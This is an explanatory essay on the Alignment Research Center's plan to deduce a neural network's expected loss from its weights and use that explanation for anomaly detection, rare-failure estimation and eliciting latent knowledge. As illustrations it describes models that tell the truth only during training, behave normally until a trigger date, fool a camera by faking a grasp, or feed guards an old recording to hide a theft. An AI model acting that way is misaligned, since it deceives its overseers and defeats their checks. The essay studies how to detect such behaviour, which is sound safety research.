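# Would explaining a neural network's loss also make it safe? The argument and its gaps

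## What it means to explain a network's loss, and what is claimed to follow

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by running it on examples, scoring each output with a number called the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The trained network often works very well, but the engineers have no explanation of why it works. They therefore judge it by testing, which gives evidence only about inputs like the ones tested. A network can pass every test and still behave badly in a rare situation or in one that arises only after release.

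The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to replace some of that testing with deduction. Its researchers argue that one could work out a network's average performance from its weights by reasoning about how the network operates, and that this reasoning would be far more useful than the resulting number. They say it would help to catch outputs that the network produced for unusual reasons, estimate how often the network fails in ways too rare to observe, and find out what information it has learned.

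### Sampling an average and deducing one

Write θ for the weights, x for an input and ℓ(θ, x) for the loss on that input. For a network that has to pick one answer out of several, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Training inputs come from some probability distribution D, the training distribution, and the expected loss is the average over it:

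L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], with x drawn from D.

The usual way to estimate L(θ) is to draw N inputs from D, run the network on each, and average the losses. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the loss divided by N, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many inputs. Sampling is hard to beat because it is reliable and works on any network. It is also pure induction, since it presumes that the network does well on other inputs because it did well on the sampled ones.

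A mechanistic estimate deduces the same quantity from the weights. Eric Neyman illustrated the difference in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a network takes strings of n bits, and a crude first analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. The sampling estimate is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly 0 when n is large, because it counts the hundred checked inputs but does not generalize from them. Justifying a mechanistic estimate of 1 would require finding something in the network's structure that makes the output 1.

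That looks perverse without the worry behind it, which is that a network may behave differently under test than it does elsewhere. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer (2026) gives the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every component of the network as well as to the whole.

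ARC's programme builds on this with two further objects. The explanation, π, is a formal description of the network's structure (older ARC texts call it a "heuristic explanation" or "heuristic argument"). The estimator, G, is an algorithm that takes the weights and π and returns a mechanistic estimate. ARC expects that π may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, but only G has to be able to use it. ARC wants a complete understanding that a machine can calculate with, whereas most research on the insides of neural networks aims at a partial one that a person can hold in mind.

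If G only has to return one number, π can trivially satisfy the requirement by consisting of that number. ARC therefore requires G to give good estimates for a whole family of questions about the network, on average over randomly chosen questions, using a single π of roughly the network's size. This requirement matters later because a π that only stated the average loss would be useless for any safety task.

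### A network with ten parameters

The clearest worked case comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that Jacob Hilton described in a post of the same name. The smallest network he discusses has ten weights. It reads two numbers, first x₀ and then x₁, and was trained to name the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller one. When both numbers come from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The aim is to derive that error rate without running the network.

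The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads its inputs one at a time and carries a small memory from each step to the next. Here the memory is two units, each of which passes on its input if that is positive and gives zero otherwise. One can rescale the units without changing anything the network does, so that the weights on the incoming number become exactly +1 and −1. After the first number the two units hold

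u = max(0, x₀) and v = max(0, −x₀),

so that one carries x₀ when it is positive and the other carries its size when it is negative. After the second number they hold

u′ = max(0, x₁ − a·u + b·v) and v′ = max(0, −x₁ + c·u − d·v).

The final output depends on the difference between two scores, Δ = Q·v′ − P·u′. The network picks the second position if Δ is positive and the first if Δ is negative. Inspecting the weights shows that a, b, c, d, P and Q are all positive, that a and d are at most 1, and that b and c are at least 1.

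If a, b, c and d were all exactly 1, then u′ would be max(0, x₁ − x₀), v′ would be max(0, x₀ − x₁), and Δ would always have the right sign. Hilton built that network by hand, and it is 100% accurate. The trained network only comes close to it, which leaves the question of where its errors occur.

Take x₀ positive, so that v is zero. If x₁ is larger than c·x₀, only the first unit is active, Δ is negative, and the answer is correct, since x₁ is then also larger than x₀. If x₁ is smaller than a·x₀, only the second unit is active, Δ is positive, and the answer is again correct. In between, both units are active and

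Δ = (a·P + c·Q)·x₀ − (P + Q)·x₁.

The answers are perfect only if this changes sign exactly where x₁ equals x₀, which requires a·P + c·Q to equal P + Q. In the trained network, the two sides agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. When x₀ is negative, b and d replace a and c, and the two sides agree about as closely.

So every error lies in one of two thin wedges, between the line x₁ = x₀ and a line whose slope differs from it by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, that difference turns a line by half as much in radians, and with two wedges the angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of independent Gaussian numbers are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, so the share of inputs that fall in the wedges is their angle divided by a full turn: 1 in 2π × 2,048, which is about 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to that. The deduction takes a handful of arithmetic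 operations where sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. (Strictly, it gives the accuracy and not the loss that training minimised. ARC treats the two as near enough interchangeable here.)

For this network, π would be the list of facts about a, b, c, d, P and Q, and G would be the procedure that turns them into an angle. The same facts determine how the network behaves on any other distribution of inputs. For example, the derivation shows where the wedges are, and the network would be wrong on every input if it received only pairs from inside them. This works because the derivation goes through every region of possible inputs, which nobody can do for a large network.

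### When an explanation is complete

A derivation might reach the right number by luck, or despite having missed something. ARC tests for this with surprise accounting, which Hilton introduced in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It adds two amounts of surprise, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing a particular way. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, which depends on how many times something turns out to hold for no given reason. The second is the surprise that remains in the behaviour given the explanation.

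Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, a TRUE output for each of the 256 possible input combinations is as surprising as a coin flip, at one bit each, so the total is 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR of random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so the total drops to about 107. A fuller explanation, that the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half, takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise about the outputs, because the OR of a statement and its negation is always true. Hilton built the circuit this way, so there was no further pattern to find. In general, he counts an explanation as complete when its total surprise falls to the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the thing explained.

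For the ten-parameter network, checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Checking which of x₀ and x₁ has the larger coefficient in the four regions where a single unit is active takes 4. The two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2¹¹, take 11 bits each, or 22 together. The total is 40, with almost nothing left over, since the calculation is essentially exact. (The 4 bits look like double counting, because with one unit active the ratio of the coefficients is just a, b, c or d, and the size checks have already covered those.) Whether 40 is the right total is less certain. Hilton says only that it plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training applied, since the two near-equalities probably took optimisation to produce. Nobody has measured that amount independently. The verdict of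 "full understanding" is reasonable here, but it rests partly on judgement, even for a network this small.

### How far this reaches

The region-by-region method does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the computation. Checking them one by one soon makes the explanation longer, in bits, than the weights.

The next larger network reads three numbers, has four memory units and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate of its accuracy is roughly as good as sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they understand the network more or less fully, though they are less sure about this one.

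The next network reads ten numbers, has sixteen units and 432 weights, and reaches 95.3% accuracy. ARC has explained only five of its units. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far, and others compute something like "the largest number so far, leaving one out". Using that idea, ARC built a larger network by hand, with 22 units, that reaches 99%. But most of the other eleven units in the trained network have dense connections that nobody has untangled, the approximation errors accumulate, and the partial explanation doesn't give an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider even an estimate that only matched sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

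Martin Keane, a reader of the post, made some progress by noting which units are active at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so its whole run reduces to a single matrix that can be analysed with ordinary algebra. But his formulas cover only sequences in which just two of the numbers matter, and he was not sure he had done what was asked. Another reader closely fitted the activity of four units with a simple formula based on the running maximum, the running second maximum and the time since the maximum appeared. That kind of fit comes from watching the network run, whereas a mechanistic explanation would have to derive the same relations from the weights.

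In August 2026, a commenter made a bolder claim in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano's statement on resuming the leadership of ARC. The commenter reported having computed the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, equal to the sampled value in every digit. The code is private, and the match is too close to be convincing, because sampling noise at this accuracy falls below the sixth decimal only after something like a hundred billion runs. An exact match therefore suggests that the method sorted the errors of one particular sample into categories rather than deducing how many errors to expect. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". He presumably meant explaining them with methods that could run automatically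 and scale up, since Hilton had already worked through the ten-weight network by hand.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Their weights are random, so there is no learned structure to describe and π can be empty. Winer reports an estimator that beats sampling for one common type of random network, and in June 2026 ARC opened a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, with at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on it. π is meant to capture the structure that training produces, and Winer says ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of that structure.

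### The argument in six steps

ARC wants explanations to help with three tasks. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output produced by a different mechanism from the one that produced such outputs in training. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means extracting the information a model has about a situation when its outputs, or the sensors people rely on, may be misleading.

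The argument that one explanation would serve all of them is spread over several ARC documents. Put in order, it goes like this.

1. **The loss has an explanation.** For a trained network there is a π, not much longer than the weights, from which G can deduce the expected loss on D.
2. **The explanation applies to single inputs.** Although π accounts for an average, one can take a new input and ask how far the mechanisms in π account for what the network did on that input.
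3. **A mismatch marks an anomaly.** If the output looks ordinary but the mechanisms in π do not account for it, some other mechanism produced it, and the case deserves suspicion.
4. **Anomaly verdicts reveal what the model knows.** When a model predicts reassuring camera images of a diamond in a vault, the verdict on its reasons tells whether it expects the diamond to be there or only the images. More generally, ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes looking for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output as a way to locate the things in the world that the model represents.
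5. **The same explanation gives the probability of rare failures.** Attach to the network a second program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The failure probability is then the average of that program's result, an expected value just as the loss is, and G can estimate it even if no sample contains a failure.
6. **All this carries over to other distributions.** A failure that almost never happens on D may be common after release. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Someone who understood why the model does well on D could predict when it would stop doing well.

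Every other step depends on step 1. If step 2 fails, so do steps 3 and 4, but step 5 could still hold because it doesn't require judging individual inputs. Step 6 is the one safety can't do without, because the inputs a system meets in use are never quite the same as those in its training. It is also the most open to objection. A part of the network that does nothing on D, such as a mechanism that stays inactive until 2032, contributes nothing to L(θ), so an explanation of L(θ) can be exact and still omit it.

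### Who holds it

Christiano set out the first four steps in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. He started from regularities in a model's predictions rather than from its loss. He acknowledged that ARC lacked an adequate notion of explanation, and wrote partly to show why one would be useful. He also hoped the method would catch a model that answers honestly in training for strategic reasons and dishonestly later. Hilton's 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, presented low probability estimation, alongside anomaly detection, as a second use of the same explanations. In 2025, as Neyman describes, the target changed to matching or beating sampling, which at least gave the researchers a way to tell whether they were making progress.

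Not everyone who worked on the programme still believes in it. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, wrote that year in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that he was less worried about the specific theoretical obstacles than about the fact that nobody knew what any of the planned algorithms could look like. Winer, who is still at ARC, is not much more optimistic about steps 2 and 3. In June 2026 he described anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme that was mostly on hold. He says that the idea of a low loss "for the wrong reasons" makes sense in English, but that no one has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

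Christiano's statement two months later relies mainly on step 6. He plans to explain a network's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, and then train against those predictions. He names two bets, both about step 1. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His one example of how explanations would lead to safety is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An explanation of its training performance would let researchers predict that it will stop telling the truth when it no longer believes this. He grants that it should not be obvious that this solves the heart of the problem,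 but says that after thinking about alignment for a long time he is confident it would.

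## Why the loss on the training distribution is the quantity to explain

Step 1 of the argument is to explain the network's expected loss on the training distribution. ARC chose this quantity because of how training works and what an automated search for explanations would require, even though anyone can measure the average loss by running the network and none of the three safety tasks is about that average.

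### The case for expected loss

The loss is a well-defined number. Engineers write down its formula before training starts, so L(θ) has exactly one value for given weights and a given distribution, whereas "how honest is this model?" has no such value. This matters because nobody could write out an explanation as large as the network, so a computer would have to search for it, and a search needs a score. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argued that, for research on the insides of networks in general, a precise goal gives a better chance of handing the work over to gradient descent, the usual training procedure. An estimate of the loss is at least either close to the true value or not, though Matolcsi, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, called it "a little fuzzy" what counts as having explained a model's behaviour well enough.

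It is also easy to find out which. A few thousand sampled inputs pin down L(θ) quite closely, so researchers can grade a mechanistic estimate of it. They can't do that for the probability of a failure too rare to sample, which is the kind of number they eventually want. The loss lets a method build up a record on a quantity with a known answer. (The record would not transfer automatically, since a method could be good on ordinary inputs and poor on strange ones.)

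The loss can also be explained from the first update onwards, which matters because ARC wants to build the explanation alongside the network from the beginning. A language model spends most of its training on pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. During pretraining, the network has no task and takes no actions, so it has no good or bad conduct to explain.

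The most basic reason to explain the loss is that training selected the weights for low loss. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If it gives every token the same probability, its loss is the natural logarithm of 50,000, or about 10.8. If training brings the loss down to 3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. Very few random settings of the weights would do this well, so the low loss is surprising, and ARC thinks surprising facts of this sort have reasons. Its researchers call this the no-coincidence principle, after the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In the version Winer gives for ARC, whenever a computation behaves in a way that a simple estimate would not predict, something in its structure accounts for the difference.

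In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano defends the principle by pointing to the history of mathematics and physics. For example, someone might expect a search algorithm to solve 1% of a set of random puzzles and then see it solve 99%. In essentially every such case, he says, people have eventually found an analysis that agrees with the experiment. Neural networks are the exception so far. GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems at a high rate, and nobody can derive that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks such networks differ from the earlier cases only in size.

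The loss may be more than a convenient starting point, because a full explanation of it should cover everything the network learned. Gradient descent changes a weight only according to how the change would affect the loss, so training doesn't push the network towards changes that have no effect on the loss. Whatever the network learned, it learned because doing so lowered the loss at the time. Christiano applies a version of this argument to facts about the world. He argues that if ARC's methods learned everything about the environment that they needed to predict the loss, they would capture at least everything the model could have learned about the environment.

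This proves less than it seems to, because the claim is about the whole history of training, whereas L(θ) is an average for the finished network. Each update comes from the loss on one small batch of examples at one moment. An update that improves the predictions on that batch also has side effects on what the network does elsewhere. Something that helped early in training may contribute nothing by the end, in which case an exact account of the final loss can leave it out. Practical training methods also add terms that don't come from the data, such as a steady pull towards smaller weights.

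### Other things one might explain

The variance of the outputs is also a single well-defined number that is easy to measure, but it does not measure how good the outputs are. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with 1 or 0, and the right answer is yes half the time. The variance of its output is 1/4 whether it is always right, always wrong, or tossing a coin. ARC compares the error of an estimate to the variance in the formulas below, but does not treat the variance as the quantity to explain.

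A more serious alternative is to explain why a catastrophe detector, the program that step 5 attaches to the network, almost never goes off. Matolcsi says that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last half-year there assumed such a detector. This target directs effort towards the parts of the network that matter for safety. However, it needs a detector that people can trust, and it provides little guidance to the search for explanations early in pretraining. A network with random weights produces gibberish, which no detector would label a catastrophe. The lack of alarms needs explaining only once the network can do serious harm, and by then the network has already learned most of what there is to explain.

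At the other extreme, no method can be expected to produce an explanation that answers every question about a network. Neyman's post for ARC points out that some networks can take a computer program as part of their input and run it. Answering every question about such a network would mean predicting what every possible program does, using a π written before anyone had chosen the program.

### The matching sampling principle

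ARC settled on the matching sampling principle, a goal that falls between explaining one number and answering every question about a network. It is easiest to understand by starting with Neyman's first attempt at it, which fails.

Let M be an architecture, meaning the layout of a network before anyone has set its weights, and write M_θ(x) for the output of the network with weights θ on an input x. The output can be any number of interest, such as the loss. The input is a string of n random bits. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the first part of M can be a generator that turns random bits into, say, realistic pictures of animals, with a classifier behind it. The first attempt then says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every ε greater than 0:

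- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), that is, at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so G has to be as accurate as sampling in about the same time. With ε = 0.01, G has to come within a hundredth of a standard deviation of the true average in about the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times.

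This version still allows π to be just the answer, the loophole already mentioned. For a network that outputs 0 or 1, the exact average is a count divided by 2ⁿ, and the count takes only n + 1 bits to write down. A π made of those bits meets every condition except being "mechanistic", which is undefined.

ARC's repair gives the network two inputs, a context c and the random bits x, and fixes π before anyone chooses c. For a language model, c might be the opening of a document and x might determine how the document goes on, so that each c poses a question of its own: how well will the model do from here? The bounds on time and length stay as they were, but the condition on the error becomes

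E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is the average over randomly chosen contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over x with c held fixed. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate. A π of a trillion numbers can't list them, so it has to contain something from which G can work them out. A π that held only the overall average might still pass when ε is large, because the permitted error is then large too. But the principle requires one π that works for every ε.

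The repaired version guarantees good answers only on average over c. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the typical variance is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. The permitted average squared error is then 0.00001. G could meet that bound by being exactly right on almost every context and completely wrong on one in 100,000. Making ε ten times smaller tightens the bound but allows the running time to grow a hundredfold. People don't choose safety questions at random, and the principle doesn't guarantee a good answer to any particular question.

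### Why ARC thinks sampling can be matched

Readers may reasonably doubt that deduction could match sampling on every network. Neyman's argument uses a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, that gap is too large to be a fluke. Sampling would reveal it after about 10,000 runs. For G to match sampling, something about the circuit has to explain the gap.

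Parts of the circuit may share inputs, which makes their values correlated. For example, in (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an analysis that treats the brackets as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the whole expression is true exactly when all three bits are 1. A π that records the double use of x₂ lets G correct the mistake without running the circuit.

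Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then 1,024 cases to consider, and 49% of them may give a 1 for no particular reason. In ARC's scheme, π contains the fact that only ten bits matter, and G uses its allotted time to go through the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and treats each of the rest as equally likely to give a 0 or a 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

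π holds the structure, and G uses its computing time to handle whatever has no structure. If G still does worse than sampling, ARC attributes the failure to structure missing from π. This diagnosis is hard to refute, because anyone shown a network where G fails can reply that its structure hasn't been found yet. But a long run of failures on networks small enough to search thoroughly would count against the principle.

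The limit on the length of π rests on a similar intuition. Neyman argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object had much more structure than its own size allows for. The limit also has a practical motive, since updating a π about as large as the weights would take about as much compute at each training step as updating the weights.

In Neyman's example with 512 checks, G beats sampling, but not by a dramatic margin, which is why the principle is stated in terms of matching sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on the highly structured networks that training produces. The principle remains a conjecture except for the random networks on which ARC's estimators already match sampling.

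### Building the explanation during training

Even if the conjecture is true, it only says that a suitable π exists. A safety team would have to find it. Neyman therefore gives a second version, "train and explain", in which a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. The seed stands for all the chance in training: the initial weights and the choice of examples at each step. E may take at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and the condition on the error becomes an average over seeds as well:

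E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

A single G has to work for every training algorithm, while E can be specific to one. ARC pictures E running in parallel with training and adding to π whenever gradient descent adds structure to the weights. If E takes as long as T, explaining a network doubles the computation needed to produce it. Neyman considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. A developer racing competitors might disagree, and E could turn out to take longer than T by some constant factor.

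Winer gives a reason from cryptography why E should run during training instead of starting from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the scrambled code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights were like that, nobody could recover its structure from the finished weights, but someone who had recorded each piece of structure as it formed during training would still have it. Winer's overview for ARC calls monitoring of training necessary for methods that have to hold up against an adversary.

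The arrangement also means that G uses π without verifying it. Suppose the training algorithm tries a vast number of random weight settings and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high by chance, and nothing in the weights explains or proves it. E can record that the search took place because it followed the search, but G cannot check the record. ARC considered requiring explanations that G can verify, but found that this would multiply G's running time by the number of weights, which is infeasible for a network with a trillion weights. The guarantee therefore depends on somebody having run E correctly throughout training.

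### What Matolcsi doubted

Matolcsi set out his doubts about the plan in three posts in 2025, which ARC recommends to readers interested in the objections. The first post is about finding explanations, and two of its complaints concern the choice of loss as the target.

One difficulty is that an explanation built in pretraining has to serve every later use of the network. During pretraining, E would explain why the network predicts text well. But the questions that safety depends on come up in post-training, when developers turn the network into an assistant or an agent. For instance, they might want to know why the actions of an AI guarding a diamond keep resulting in pictures of a safe diamond. ARC answered that the explanation of the text predictions should be rich enough for people to adapt easily to these questions. Matolcsi grants that this is possible in principle. Pretraining produces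 general abilities that a little post-training can adapt to specific uses, so an explanation of those abilities might be just as adaptable. He still finds it daunting to promise a fully general explanation of everything a model can do before anyone knows what they will ask.

He also worries that a company may no longer train models from scratch and only refine a base model from an earlier year. Nobody would have run E while that base model was learning, so ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

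Matolcsi's other complaint is about what he calls capacity allocation. The search for explanations has a limited budget, which ARC thinks of as a percentage of the computing power used for training. A large model contains an enormous number of facts that one could explain further, and the budget has to go to those that could conceal a danger. ARC's plan at the time was to write a scoring rule for explanations that reflected how much each fact mattered, then have an optimiser search for explanations that scored well, but Matolcsi saw no way to write such a rule.

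His example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth, but has learned no connection between them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that only lists them. A scoring rule that rewarded such derivations would lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. The search could continue like this indefinitely, and might run out of compute before it reached anything about deception. Yet the same rule would have to reward breaking down "the model behaves well when people test it" into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests is a way to get it", if that was how the model really worked.

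ARC's fallback was to explain only as much as the model itself knows. Matolcsi couldn't see what that meant in practice. It may not make sense for small networks like those in AlgZoo, which can hardly be said to know anything. He also points out that people's minds are full of regularities they can't explain, and he expects the same of AI systems. The catastrophe detector didn't solve the problem for him either. In theory, one could trace its output backwards to find which parts of the network deserve attention, but ARC had no method for doing this.

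A reader of the post answered that gradient descent already solves this problem. Nobody specifies that a language model should memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learn a general rule for falling fruit. Training produces that division by lowering the loss, and a search for explanations could rely on the same pressure. Someone, apparently Matolcsi, replied that training can allocate capacity well because it selects only for performance and simplicity. A search for explanations has to account reliably for scheming, even where scheming doesn't affect performance, while leaving out everything else that doesn't affect performance.

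### From explaining the loss to explaining the model

A long 2026 reply to the post is almost certainly by Christiano. The writer mentions being back at ARC and contrasts learning about the data with "testing computational machinery", a phrase also used in *Returning to ARC*. He says the plan has become much more concrete in the past year and no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation.

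The reply replaces the single estimator with a family, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate and m is the amount of computation allowed. If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a random network, π can be empty and the estimate should simply improve as m grows. If X comes from a trained network, π should supply the structure that makes the network different from a random one. For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano hopes for one π of about a trillion numbers that would let G estimate the answers to random questions about the network as well as it does for random networks with an empty π. E would learn π during training to explain the model itself, not to answer any particular question.

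This applies the division of labour from the circuit with ten relevant bits to a whole model. The many unimportant details no longer take up space in π, because they are covered by running G for longer. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the goal as an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding that never drops detail to save effort, with larger models taking more computing power. He adds that ARC is willing to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

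The example of the apples and the Moon is less of a problem for this plan. The model stored the two facts separately, and π may be as large as the model, so π can store them separately too. Nobody has to find a deeper theory than the one in the weights. The worry about pretraining also changes, because E would keep updating π through post-training instead of converting a finished explanation of text prediction into something else. The old base model is still as difficult a case as before, though, since nobody would have followed the part of training in which most of the structure appeared.

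Christiano accepts that ARC still has to allocate capacity by deciding which facts about the data to model. The loss keeps a special role here because the facts to learn are those needed to predict it. A π for typical questions also doesn't automatically cover a specific one. He notes that a question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice on top of π. For a short question, that is a tiny addition to a trillion numbers, but he doesn't explain in the reply how to find the right bits.

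The new target is also much harder to reach. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC was prepared to accept some facts about a game without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. Christiano now wants to explain everything in a purely computational setting. His example is a chess program that is 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen. ARC should be able to deduce such a figure from the program's workings, more accurately than by playing out the games. He acknowledges that these changes make the whole agenda look much more ambitious, and says they move the difficulty into its earlier steps. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the update.

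The first premise of the argument has therefore changed. It used to be that a trained network has a π from which G can deduce the expected loss. ARC now relies on the broader premise that a trained network has a π from which G can answer typical questions about the network, including what its expected loss is. Researchers can still test this premise by drawing contexts at random and comparing G's answers with samples. But an accurate estimate of the loss, which would have established the old premise for a given network, is not enough to establish the new one.

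## From an explanation of the average to a verdict on one input

Suppose step 1 succeeds, and a developer has a π from which G can deduce how well a network does on average. Step 2 applies that π to a single new input, x*. Running the network on x* shows how well it does on that input, but not whether a good result came about in the same way as the good results in training.

In a short talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman illustrates the problem with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned instead to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. A second camera would have exposed that trick, but a more capable system could learn to exploit gaps in any kind of oversight. Neyman hopes that the system's activations, the numbers its units compute on the way to an output, would still differ between doing a task and faking it.

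One could simply record the activations on D and flag any input that produces unusual ones. Neyman objects that this treats every direction in which the activations can vary as equally important, although some affect behaviour far more than others. It may also fail if anomalies don't show up as a linear function of the activations. He would let the explanation pick out what to look at:

1. Find an explanation of why the model does so well on D. It will refer to certain features, which are quantities computed from the activations (the product of three of them, say).
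2. Compute the same features on x*.
3. Predict from those features alone how well the model should do on x*.
4. Flag x* if the model does well where the features predict that it should not.

The method assumes that the model does what people want throughout D. If the model sometimes cheated on D, cheating would be one of the normal reasons for its success.

### A diamond in a vault

ARC's usual example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Suppose a model controls the vault's defences, and its loss is 0 if the cameras still show the diamond after an hour and 1 if they don't. (In ARC's original version, the model only predicts what the cameras will show, but the reasoning is the same.) In 99% of the cases in D, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. In the other 1%, a thief has taken it and the cameras show an empty vault, so the average loss is 0.01.

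Suppose also that one feature of the activations, d, is 1 when the diamond is going to stay in the vault and 0 when it isn't. Then π can consist of the facts that d is 1 on 99% of D and that the cameras show whatever is in the vault. G correctly derives an average loss of 0.01 from these facts. On x*, the model lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the cameras an old recording. Now d is 0, so π implies that the cameras will show an empty vault and the loss will be 1. The actual loss is 0, and the detector flags the mismatch.

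| What happens | d | Loss implied by π | Actual loss | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays, cameras show it | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Diamond gone, cameras show an empty vault | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Diamond gone, cameras show a diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Diamond stays, cameras break down | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The detector ignores an open theft, because the loss already reveals it.

This example is easy because it includes d from the start. ARC's own account of the normal reason is closer to what a detailed model of the world might contain. In that account, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes. ARC argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica were correct to the last atom, because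 the atoms normally stay in place by withstanding small disturbances, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave no trace.

### How much G may look at

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, state the rule formally. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, which plays the part of π. The developer looks for a Π that gives a low value to

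G(E[ℓ(θ, x)] | Π), with x drawn from D.

Without any arguments, G should estimate the loss as if the weights were random, which means a high loss. A low estimate therefore shows that Π contains reasons for the network's success. The developer then takes an x* on which the network's loss is low and computes

G(ℓ(θ, x*) | Π).

If this is low too, the reasons that explain the network's performance on D also explain its performance on x*. If it is high, the network did well on x* for some other reason, and the developer flags x*.

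The G in the 2024 paper does less than the G in the matching sampling principle, which may use its computing time to work out whatever π leaves out. On a single input, that G could run the network and get the exact loss, leaving no mismatch to report. The 2024 paper's G uses only the arguments it receives, and the test depends on this restriction. It need not even return 4 for 2 × 2 if no argument includes that calculation.

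G also needs some information about x*, since in the vault example it must have a way to determine that d is 0. The formula gives G only Π, whereas in Neyman's talk G uses features computed on x*. If G had a full record of the network's run on x*, it could take the loss directly from the last line. So G must receive the features that Π mentions and nothing else that reveals the outcome. Neither source explains how to separate those features from other revealing information in a large network.

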